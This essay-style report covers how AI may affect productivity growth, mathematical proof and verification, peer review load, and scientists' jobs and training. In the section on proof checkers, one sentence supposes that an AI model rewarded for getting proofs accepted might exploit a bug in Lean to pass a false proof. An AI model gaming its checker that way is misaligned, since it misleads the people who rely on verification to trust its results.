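Daron Acemoglu's estimate is the best-known low one. He puts the gain in total factor productivity, the economists' term for economy-wide productivity, at no more than 0.55% over ten years. That is less than 0.06 percentage points a year. As Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) explains, his method needs two numbers:

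productivity gain = share of the economy that AI affects × cost saving in that share

If AI cuts costs by 15% in tasks that make up 4% of the economy, for example, productivity rises by 0.6%. This is a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate, because the formula leaves out any effect of AI on how quickly new ideas arrive.

According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel accepted Acemoglu's method but questioned his choices of data, and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his estimate. The Penn Wharton Budget Model counts 42% of jobs as potentially exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least half the activities in each. Exposure sets only an upper limit on automation, since automating an exposed task may not be profitable.

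The other reply is that he omits the most important channel. Agrawal and colleagues argue that even modest changes to how science produces knowledge could do more for long-run growth than large savings on existing tasks. They would consider a rise in growth from 2% to 4% transformational. When Jones and Tonetti added a one-time 25% rise in research productivity to their January simulation, output after 20 years was 22% above its earlier path, instead of 4%. In the simple equation, the same improvement could add at most 8%. The gain is larger in their model because faster research also speeds up automation.

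Acemoglu's decision to leave science out makes sense for medicine, because a drug that AI designs today will probably spend most of the decade in development. It is harder to defend for software, where METR has tentatively found that AI roughly doubled the pace of model improvement at Anthropic. If that is right, AI has already sped up some research. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of what AI will save on today's tasks, to which the value of faster discovery should be added.

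### Research or everything else

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, disputes that research is the most important channel. The argument starts from the sources of past growth. US output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official estimates, private research accounts for 0.2 percentage points of this, and Epoch AI adds another 0.2 for public research, which brings research to only about a fifth of the total. Investment in more and better equipment accounts for around half, and factors such as improved management and learning on the job explain much of the rest.

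American employers spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. Epoch AI concludes that a technology able to do both kinds of work would create most of its value outside research. Companies would have an extra reason to use it outside research, because they capture only part of the value of their discoveries.

The other half of the argument is that AI would probably transform ordinary work before it fully took over science. Epoch AI judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The other eight involve handling samples, operating equipment or managing long projects. An AI system that could do all 14 could do most other jobs too.

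Growth accounting may understate the value of research, however. Firms invest in new equipment partly because someone has invented something better. In a standard growth model where capital earns a third of income, each percentage point of productivity growth eventually adds another half point of growth through investment. Research would then account for 0.6 of the 1.9 points, or nearly a third. This is considerably higher than Epoch AI's estimate, but most growth would still come from other causes.

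Epoch AI calculates that even if all productivity growth came from research, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of a 1% increase in labour.

The argument about timing is weaker, because AI can speed up research without taking over a scientist's whole job. AlphaFold does only one task, yet it has had widespread effects on biology. Laboratory work limits how much partial automation can speed up research, but such bottlenecks are smaller in software and mathematics. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that software research could sustain an acceleration by itself, because new algorithms need testing on scarce chips. One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If thinking and computing power were no easier to substitute for each other, Epoch AI says, an acceleration would die out before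 making AI ten times as efficient.

Epoch AI accepts that fully automating research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which would more than double the American rate. But it argues that automating everything else would add more, perhaps bringing growth to ten times its present rate.

### What national statistics can show

People most often quote labour productivity, or output per hour of work. It rises when AI helps workers finish tasks faster, when discoveries lead to better products, and when firms buy more equipment. Spending on data centres can therefore raise output per hour without any new ideas. Total factor productivity removes the effect of extra equipment, at least in principle, so it is a better indicator of the effects of research.

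Imas reviews US productivity figures up to March 2026 in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* After upward revisions, output per hour outside farming was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. It had grown by 2.8% over the latest year, compared with an average of 2.2% a year over six years. The economist Jason Furman, who had doubted that AI's effect was visible in such data, now agrees with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford that it is. Imas also sees signs of AI in the figures, but calls this far from the final word.

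Productivity did better than forecasters expected, but these figures don't show why, since the same six years included a pandemic, a wave of new businesses and an investment boom. Evidence from firms is mixed. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 American executives whose answers about revenue implied that AI raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and about half that in manufacturing. The executives believed the gains were considerably larger. In Denmark, a study of 25,000 workers ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or working hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

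The 2026 productivity figures are almost useless for measuring AI's effect on research. Epoch AI estimates that research normally contributes 0.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If AI had already made all American research 25% more productive, and firms had used every result immediately, growth would have risen by 0.1 points. Ordinary revisions to the data can easily be larger than that. Any effect of AI visible in the 2026 figures almost certainly comes from people doing existing work faster.

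Faster research is likely to raise economic growth only after a delay, because medical discoveries must go through trials and firms must reorganise to use other discoveries. Factories once ran all their machines from a single steam-driven shaft, and owners who merely replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. Oettl notes that productivity rose only after 30 to 40 years, when firms had built new factories around separate motors. EIG adds that new ideas now seem to spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, which could lengthen the delay.

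Reorganising can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm assigns ten of its 100 employees to redesign its work around AI. Its output falls by up to 10%, and the statistics don't count the redesign as an investment. When the new system starts working, output rises and productivity looks better than it should, because the investment was never counted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Weak productivity figures are therefore equally compatible with eventual success and with AI being less useful than its supporters believe.

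The evidence that automated research was raising growth would be stronger if total factor productivity showed a rise that lasted well beyond a decade and reached industries that use new discoveries but little AI of their own. Research spending would also have to grow no faster than before, since otherwise the extra spending might explain the rise. AI could be helping even if growth stayed at 2%, because growth might have slowed without it if ideas keep getting harder to find. Charles Jones suggests that earlier inventions kept the economy on its 2% path by offsetting such a slowdown.

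A real rise in economic growth could take decades to confirm. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run. If growth usually varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, it would take roughly 36 years of data to be reasonably confident that the average had risen by half a point.

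## When results arrive faster than people can check and understand them

Faster research helps only if people can tell which of the new results are true. Scientists verify a result when they gather good evidence that it is correct. They understand it when they can explain why it is true and use the idea on other problems. Researchers used to do much of both while producing a result, but with AI a result can be verified without being understood. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A computer checked the proof, and Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, see little doubt that it is correct, but they call the written version "mostly incomprehensible".

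### What checking costs in different fields

A mathematical proof is the easiest result to check, provided someone has written it in a formal language that a computer can read. The computer checks every step, and a correct proof covers every case the theorem applies to.

Computer programs are hard to check because programmers usually test them on examples, which rarely cover every possible input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. Programmers can instead prove that a program meets its specification, but someone must first write an exact specification.

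A claim about a material requires measurements, and people can disagree about what the measurements mean. The A-Lab made its powders in 17 days, but its team took about two years to correct its claims about them. Experiments on people are even harder to check because people vary so much. *AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity* (Han, 2026) reports that only 36% of the findings held up when the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. For a new drug, the decisive check is a Phase 3 trial, which costs $89 million on average in Sertkaya and colleagues' data.

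Mathematics needs no physical experiments, and AI now does much of the proving and checking. If people still struggle to keep up with new results in mathematics, laboratory work and trials with patients cannot be the reason.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

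Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They judge at least three of the results, if correct, to be worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the cost per success was about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. An earlier OpenAI release was cheaper. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000.

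Checking the manuscripts by hand could easily cost more than producing them. If a careful reading takes an expert 40 hours, it would cost $3,800 at the $95 an hour that Anthropic's team assumed for a researcher. Reading all 722 manuscripts would take 14 people a year. Forty hours is probably too low for the hardest papers.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. That is 17 of 722 papers, or 2.4%, but the true share with problems could be higher because few people had found time to read much of the collection.

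Even a low error rate becomes a problem when new results depend on many others. If ten papers each have a 2% chance of containing a fatal mistake, a theorem that needs all ten has an 18% chance of relying on at least one such mistake. People can safely build on a long chain of unread results only if each result has passed a more reliable check than a quick reading.

### What a proof checker guarantees

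Around 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Its core is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. When Lean accepts a proof, people can know that the formal statement is true without following the argument or trusting its author.

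But the formal statement may not be the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept that statement as meaningful but reject any attempted proof. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because it could make the formal theorem easier to prove than the real one.

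The code may also cover only part of a paper. Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything.

A more recent case is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The model found a space that is topologically identical to a four-dimensional sphere but behaves differently under calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers go further and state that there are infinitely many.

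An expert can usually read a formal statement quickly, but some statements take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If one of the groups had been defined wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove.

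Someone independent also has to run the checker. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before he could confirm that Lean accepted the proof.

Finally, Lean itself has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, and an AI model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find another. Buzzard still sees no reason to expect the remaining checks on OpenAI's papers to fail. These weaknesses are small compared with those of ordinary refereeing, because people have to examine only the statement and the checker, not every step of the proof.

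AI has also made formal proofs much easier to write. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper. Avigad and colleagues hope that AI systems will routinely check their reasoning in Lean as they work, so that readers never see their errors. Understanding would then be the main constraint, since people may learn nothing from a proof that passes every check.

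### Whether an answer is worth having without an explanation

Days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

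Mathematicians treat famous problems as markers of progress because solving one used to require a new idea. Others then spent years simplifying that idea until it could be taught from a textbook. An AI system can now supply the answer without an idea that people can use, so a solution is weaker evidence of progress. The medallists fear that companies competing for answers will use up the problems that would have trained students and produced new methods.

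An attempt can be valuable even if it fails. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him learn about polynomials. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), a response to the declaration, the economist Joshua Gans recalls a similar loss in libraries, where people looking for one book often used to find a more interesting one beside it.

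Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of understanding above solving problems. He says some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded the number of results for decades, so it is odd to blame machines for producing them efficiently.

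The best reply to the declaration is that a correct result can be useful before anyone understands it. Timothy Nguyen, the other respondent, argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, a machine-checked proof is another reliable tool. Nguyen works at Google DeepMind, which competes to build systems that produce such proofs, but his employer has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

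How useful an unreadable proof is depends on what people wanted from the problem. Many theorems assume an unproved conjecture, and even an unreadable proof of that conjecture would make all of them unconditional. A counterexample can save others years of trying to prove something false, and 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples. People can use a faster algorithm without reading the proof that it works. By contrast, hardly anyone needed to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Mathematicians valued the search for a proof because of the methods it produced, so an unreadable proof would have given them very little.

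Avigad and colleagues praise two AI results, OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on them. But some formal proofs have had little use. The company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, but the researchers already working on the eight-dimensional case found its code so hard to clean up that they threw it away and started again, still with help from AI.

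Effort seems to explain part of the difference. Avigad and colleagues call most of the write-ups in the October release impenetrable and say that many diverge from the accompanying code. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better explanations and citations. If it delivers them, much of the medallists' complaint about unreadable proofs will no longer apply, but their concern that students need unsolved problems to learn on will remain.

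### More than twice as many papers to review

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 shows 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the pressure on the conference to AI tools that let people solve important problems without understanding them. It also reports increases of 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two similar conferences. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

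STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If every paper needs three reviews, each member has to write or arrange about 50, compared with 24 for 800 submissions. The committee adopted several experimental rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry the authors' names and are public. The committee hopes this will discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use AI without breaking confidentiality.
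- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but must disclose substantive use and remain responsible for their work.

The limit of five did not prevent the surge. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and even with the rules they received slightly more. Without the rules there might have been more still.

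The talk requirement is the more interesting rule because it tests whether authors understand their own result, which a Lean check or a correct paper can't show. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors prepare their slides with AI, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. That could penalise nervous speakers, and an author could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote. The talks would total nearly 700 hours of video, but reviewers don't have to watch them.

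Other conferences have chosen different limits. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows up to 25 papers per author. For 2027 it also limits each author to one paper on which no author has the publication record needed to serve as a reviewer. This links the number of submissions to the number of people who can review them, but makes it somewhat harder for newcomers to submit. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). It is also setting clearer limits on how reviewers use AI.

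Reviewers at medical journals are missing errors that would be easy to find. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Looking up a reference takes a minute, and software could do it for every submission. A fabricated reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked the source, though the paper's finding may still be right.

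Funders face a related problem, because AI makes a persuasive grant proposal easier to write. Castellacci and colleagues argue that proposals will become a weaker sign of research ability, so funders must either find new ways to judge applicants or accept that more money will go to the wrong projects. The prediction is reasonable, but they give no figures from funders on how much this has happened.

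### How well AI reviews research

Although AI may add to reviewers' work, it might also do some of it. Han cites a study in which up to 39% of the points in a language model's feedback overlapped with those of human reviewers. Human reviewers often disagree with one another too, so low overlap does not necessarily mean the model's feedback was poor. Overlap also does not show which comments were correct, since a model can repeat a common complaint without having found a real flaw. In other work that Han summarises, AI was good at catching statistical errors and formatting problems, but people were still needed to judge novelty and importance.

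Han also reports that countries' scientific productivity is 18% to 25% higher for each standard deviation of AI capability in reviewing. This is poor evidence that AI reviewing works, because Han's index includes general computing infrastructure and the use of AI in research itself, either of which could raise productivity without any change in peer review. The data also start in 2000, long before language models could review a paper.

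The automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist gives a better idea of what AI screening could do. In their test, it passed 52% of the weak papers and rejected 17% of the good ones. If 200 of STOC's 1,665 submissions deserved acceptance, software with the same error rates would pass 166 of them, along with about 762 weak papers. Human reviewers would have 44% fewer papers to read, but the conference would lose 34 papers that deserved acceptance.

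It would be safer to have AI look for specific mistakes and a person confirm them. A reviewer can quickly check a suspected gap in a proof or a reference that may not exist, but can't easily check an overall score. In a survey of researchers by the publisher IOP, 35% expected AI to harm peer review and 29% expected it to help.

### Illusions of understanding

Before these releases, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, without noticing. The evidence is better for some premises of their argument than for others.

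One premise is that scientists will give AI work they used to do themselves, including reading, analysis and reviewing. This is already happening, since nearly half the scientists in Google's survey use AI every day.

Another risk is that people will think they understand an explanation because it was easy to get. Castellacci and colleagues attribute this to a loss of friction, because researchers usually discover what they don't know by getting stuck. The closest test they cite is a pair of experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in which students learned to program with or without a language model. Average learning was the same. But students who had the model write solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. Access to AI therefore doesn't reduce understanding by itself, though some ways of using it do. These results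 would show an illusion of understanding only if the students also believed they had understood the material. Experienced scientists may also be better than students at noticing gaps in their understanding.

Messeri and Crockett also expect scientists to favour questions that suit AI and then to believe they have explored everything worth exploring. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a slightly narrower range of topics, but this is at best evidence for the first prediction, since they didn't ask scientists what they believed.

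Another premise is that scientists will treat AI as neutral, although it reflects its builders' data and choices. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues (2025) of leading models from four companies. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between two models' errors was above 0.8, where 1 would mean they always made mistakes on the same questions. A scientist who asks a second model to check the first therefore gets much less independent confirmation than it seems. It is less clear whether scientists trust AI too much. Readers rate a manuscript lower when they learn that AI helped write it, which suggests suspicion more than blind trust.

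Mathematics in late 2026 only partly fits the prediction. Results are arriving faster than people can understand them, but mathematicians know this, and thousands have signed a declaration about it. People can easily tell that they don't understand an unreadable proof. A fluent literature summary or a plausible economics paper is more likely to create an illusion of understanding, because it reads like the work of someone who understood the subject.

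Researchers could test for the illusion of understanding by giving some scientists an AI-written analysis of a dataset and asking others to analyse it themselves. Both groups would rate their understanding and then predict what would happen if one condition of the study changed. If the first group felt as confident as the second but predicted worse, Messeri and Crockett would be right about the premise their argument most depends on.

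## Scientists' jobs, skills and training

If AI does more of the analysis, writing and checking, laboratories may need fewer scientists, more scientists, or people with different skills. AI replaces a task when it does something a person used to do, and it replaces a job when the person's remaining tasks no longer justify a post. But automation can also raise demand for the remaining tasks, because laboratories may do more research if it costs less.

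Suppose a technician prepares 100 samples a week, spending 60% of the time pipetting and 40% setting up and checking. A robot then takes over the pipetting. If the laboratory still wants 100 samples, it needs only two fifths of a technician. If it wants 250, setting up and checking fill the whole week, and beyond that it has to hire. In general, employment holds steady if output grows by this factor:

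break-even growth in output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work that machines take over)

To keep the same number of scientists employed, output has to grow 2.5-fold if 60% of the work is automated and tenfold if 90% is. Few laboratories could afford even the materials for a tenfold increase.

AlphaFold seems to have raised demand for biologists. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli (2024), which found that after AlphaFold's release, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to test and interpret its predictions.

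### Four jobs in a laboratory

Technicians do much of the repetitive bench work that robots handle best. In April 2026 the Institute of Science Tokyo opened a laboratory with ten robots and no resident staff, and it plans to have about 2,000 robots by 2040, according to *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a Japanese series on how AI is changing biologists' careers. The series points out that manual skill also takes judgment. A protocol for detaching cultured cells may allow three to five minutes, for example, but the person at the microscope decides when to stop, because the right time varies with the cells. Technicians who mostly pipette could lose their jobs, while those who can spot an unhealthy culture or keep a robot running may become more valuable.

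*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) explains that a doctoral student's tasks both produce research and teach the student how to do it. If AI does the student's data analysis, the laboratory still gets the results, but the student misses the training. A supervisor who took on students mainly for their labour may want fewer of them, even if science needs to train as many as before.

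Postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary posts after a doctorate, also do a lot of analysis and drafting. Their biggest career problem is a shortage of permanent posts. Budgets determine how many of these there are, so running experiments faster doesn't create more. An earlier instalment of the Japanese series reports that Japan had 13,657 postdocs in the 2021 financial year, with an average age of 38. By the following April, only 17.2% had moved to a university teaching post or another research job. In the US, the number of postdocs in biology and biomedicine fell by 9% between 2018 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release. New PhDs could expect about $110,000 a year in industry and $54,000 as a postdoc, so a further fall would not necessarily be due to AI.

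Laboratory heads choose questions, raise money and decide which results to believe. AI can draft their grant applications, but cheaper experiments give them more projects to choose from and more results to judge. Demand for their judgment will probably rise as long as AI remains worse at it than they are. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) warns that more capable systems could eventually put senior posts at risk too.

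### When only some scientists can use AI well

In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model a workforce of AI experts, who know both their field and how to use AI in it, and ordinary workers, who lack the AI training. In *AI in Science* they apply the model to scientists. In the model, AI becomes useful for more tasks as it improves, but only experts can use it. Experts gain because they take over tasks from ordinary scientists and because research as a whole becomes more productive. Ordinary scientists lose tasks, and the rise in overall productivity makes up for only part of that loss.

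An invented example shows why the number of experts matters. A field has 100 scientists and ten equally important tasks. An expert using AI does the work of four people. Output is the geometric mean of the work done on the ten tasks, so having too few people on one task limits total output. Without AI, each task gets the work of ten people.

At first, AI helps with three of the tasks, then it improves and helps with five. If there are 20 experts, four of them now work on each AI task and do the work of 16 people. The 80 ordinary scientists divide equally among the other tasks, with 16 on each. Output is therefore 60% higher than without AI. The table compares this with a field that has 30 experts, assuming that each task earns a tenth of the field's income and the people doing it share that income equally.

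| | 20 experts | 30 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Output when AI helps with three tasks (no AI = 100) | 147 | 152 |
| Output when AI helps with five tasks | 160 | 183 |
| Gain from the improvement in AI | 9% | 21% |
| Expert's pay relative to an ordinary scientist's, before the improvement | 1.7 times | The same |
| Expert's pay relative to an ordinary scientist's, after it | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| Change in an ordinary scientist's pay | −22% | −14% |

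Adding ten experts more than doubles the gain from the same improvement in AI and leaves a smaller pay gap. This is the main argument for training more scientists to use AI instead of leaving it to a few laboratories. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?*, most disciplines still had much of this training to do in 2024.

The example leaves out the cost of training. Universities also tend to pay by rank, so experts might gain more in grants and promotions than in salary. If AI becomes easy enough for anyone to use, the skill of using it will no longer be scarce.

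Agrawal and colleagues have a second model, in which everyone has AI but people differ in their other skills. AI "opens" a task if it lets people without narrow technical training do it, as it may with data analysis in the social sciences. It "closes" a task if only specialists can benefit from using it, as may happen in theoretical physics. Opening a task can create a bottleneck elsewhere. For example, if AI draws materials scientists into designing compounds, too few may be left to make them.

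Both models are theoretical. The best-known evidence on which scientists gain most came from the Toner-Rodgers paper that MIT disowned.

### Whether AI makes research teams larger

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science: Returns, Reallocation, and Reorganization*, studied funded and rejected research proposals submitted to a large international funding agency. They extracted keywords and had a language model classify whether each project used AI, what type it used and for what purpose. They then linked the proposals to detailed budgets, team structure and later publications.

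Projects that used AI had modestly better short-run results, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful projects. AI projects differed more from other projects in how they were organised. They put more of their resources into people, had larger teams and took on a broader set of tasks, especially in developing ideas and running experiments.

This doesn't prove that AI makes teams grow, because ambitious applicants may ask for both AI and more staff. AI projects also tend to be bigger. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) found AI in 15.9% of the projects the US National Institutes of Health funded in 2025, and their average award was 13.4% larger than that of other projects. Among published papers, however, the AI papers that Hao and colleagues identified had fewer authors than others.

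*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) found no detectable change in team size through 2025. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and their 36,186 preprints, and scored each researcher's earlier work by how physical it was. If AI were changing team size, the number of authors per preprint should have changed differently in computational work, which AI can help with most, than in laboratory work. The estimated difference was 0.19 with a standard error of 0.26, so the data are compatible with a change in either direction.

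The two findings are compatible. The grant study compares projects that use AI with projects that don't, while Fourie compares researchers whose work is more suited to AI with those whose work is less suited, whether or not they use it. If few of these researchers had adopted AI, even a large effect on those who had would barely change the average. In a survey Fourie cites, only 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents in early 2026, and most of the growth had come since late December 2025.

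Fourie also has a theory in which AI first enlarges teams and then shrinks them. AI makes research cheaper, so a laboratory does more of it and hires people for the tasks that AI can't do. Eventually too few of those tasks are left. For work that AI could in principle do entirely, team size peaks when:

share of tasks that AI does = (β − r) ÷ [β × (1 − r)]

Here r is the cost of AI relative to a person doing the same task, and β measures how much extra output a laboratory gets from extra work under the same leader. With Fourie's central values, β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the peak comes when AI does 93% of the tasks. The table applies the model to a laboratory with a leader and four other members. The last column differs only in assuming a fixed budget.

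| Share of tasks that AI does | Members in Fourie's model | Members on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 93% | 26 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.4 |

Fourie's laboratory needs almost 15 times its original budget to grow to 26 members. It expands for as long as the extra research is worth its cost, but most academic laboratories cannot spend more than their grants. On a fixed budget, the team shrinks from the start. Whether AI creates research jobs may therefore depend more on funders than on the technology.

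Fourie forecasts that teams in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science will stop growing after 2027, or after 2028 allowing for slow adoption. If AI does between 80% and 100% of the tasks it could do, there is only about an even chance that team sizes will peak at all.

The division of work within research teams may already be changing. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, analyzed 117,211 papers in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that lists what each author did. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a paper's authors who helped with the writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the share who contributed to the ideas or methods fell by 2.6 points. For a team of ten, that is roughly one fewer person contributing to the ideas or methods in every four papers. The changes were concentrated in newly formed teams, while teams that had published together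 before changed little.

ChatGPT reached every field at once, so Bianchini and Coroama have no unaffected group for comparison, and something other than ChatGPT could explain the change they found. But a change that affected all fields equally would not show up in Fourie's comparison, so these results are compatible too.

### If machines do the junior work

Narrower roles may make research papers more efficient to produce while harming the junior scientists who work on them. The worry is that junior scientists develop judgment by doing routine work, so if AI takes over this work, science will eventually have too few good senior scientists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this an automation paradox, because people need expertise to supervise the machines. The argument has several premises, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

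Routine work plausibly teaches judgment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives the example of a junior scientist who runs and interprets simulations for a senior colleague and, in doing so, learns which odd results deserve a second look. The paper also cites Matt Beane's research on surgeons, warehouse workers and others who learn on the job. In experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, student programmers who had a model write their solutions understood less, which is consistent with this. But nobody has measured how much routine work a scientist needs, and the first fifty failed experiments may teach far more than the next five hundred.

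There is better evidence that students are handing work over to AI. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026, and found AI-generated writing in none from before 2023 and in 29% of those filed in 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Students from non-English-speaking countries used it more, so some of it may be help with language, which probably does a scientist little harm. Writing is also only one of the skills a doctorate teaches.

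Evidence that employers are cutting junior research posts is weak. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* cites payroll data showing that employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. The gap is widest where people use AI to automate work. Most of these workers are not scientists, and some laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold.

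No one can yet show that training with AI produces worse senior scientists, because the first students to do so have only just graduated. Gross and colleagues found that graduates with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to enter academic research, and more likely to enter industry, than others from the same programme and year. But students who already plan to leave academia have less reason to work hard on a dissertation, so their career plans may explain their AI use.

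The argument also assumes that science will still need human judgment when today's students are senior. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 might lead a laboratory around 2040. If AI can choose good questions and spot bad results by then, a shortage of experienced people will do less damage. Planning on that would be reckless, since rebuilding a generation of expertise would take decades.

### Whether training can be redesigned

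*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that students reproduce known results and run experiments by hand, even when a model has already predicted the outcome, just as schools kept teaching arithmetic after the calculator arrived. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) recommends more training in theory for social scientists. A student who has worked through a comparison of regions that adopted a policy at different times can tell when an AI system has analysed one wrongly, which a student who has only learned to run the software can't do.

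Automation could improve training. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, says that automating routine work could free time for mentoring and harder scientific tasks. A student who no longer spends months formatting data might take three projects from start to finish instead of one.

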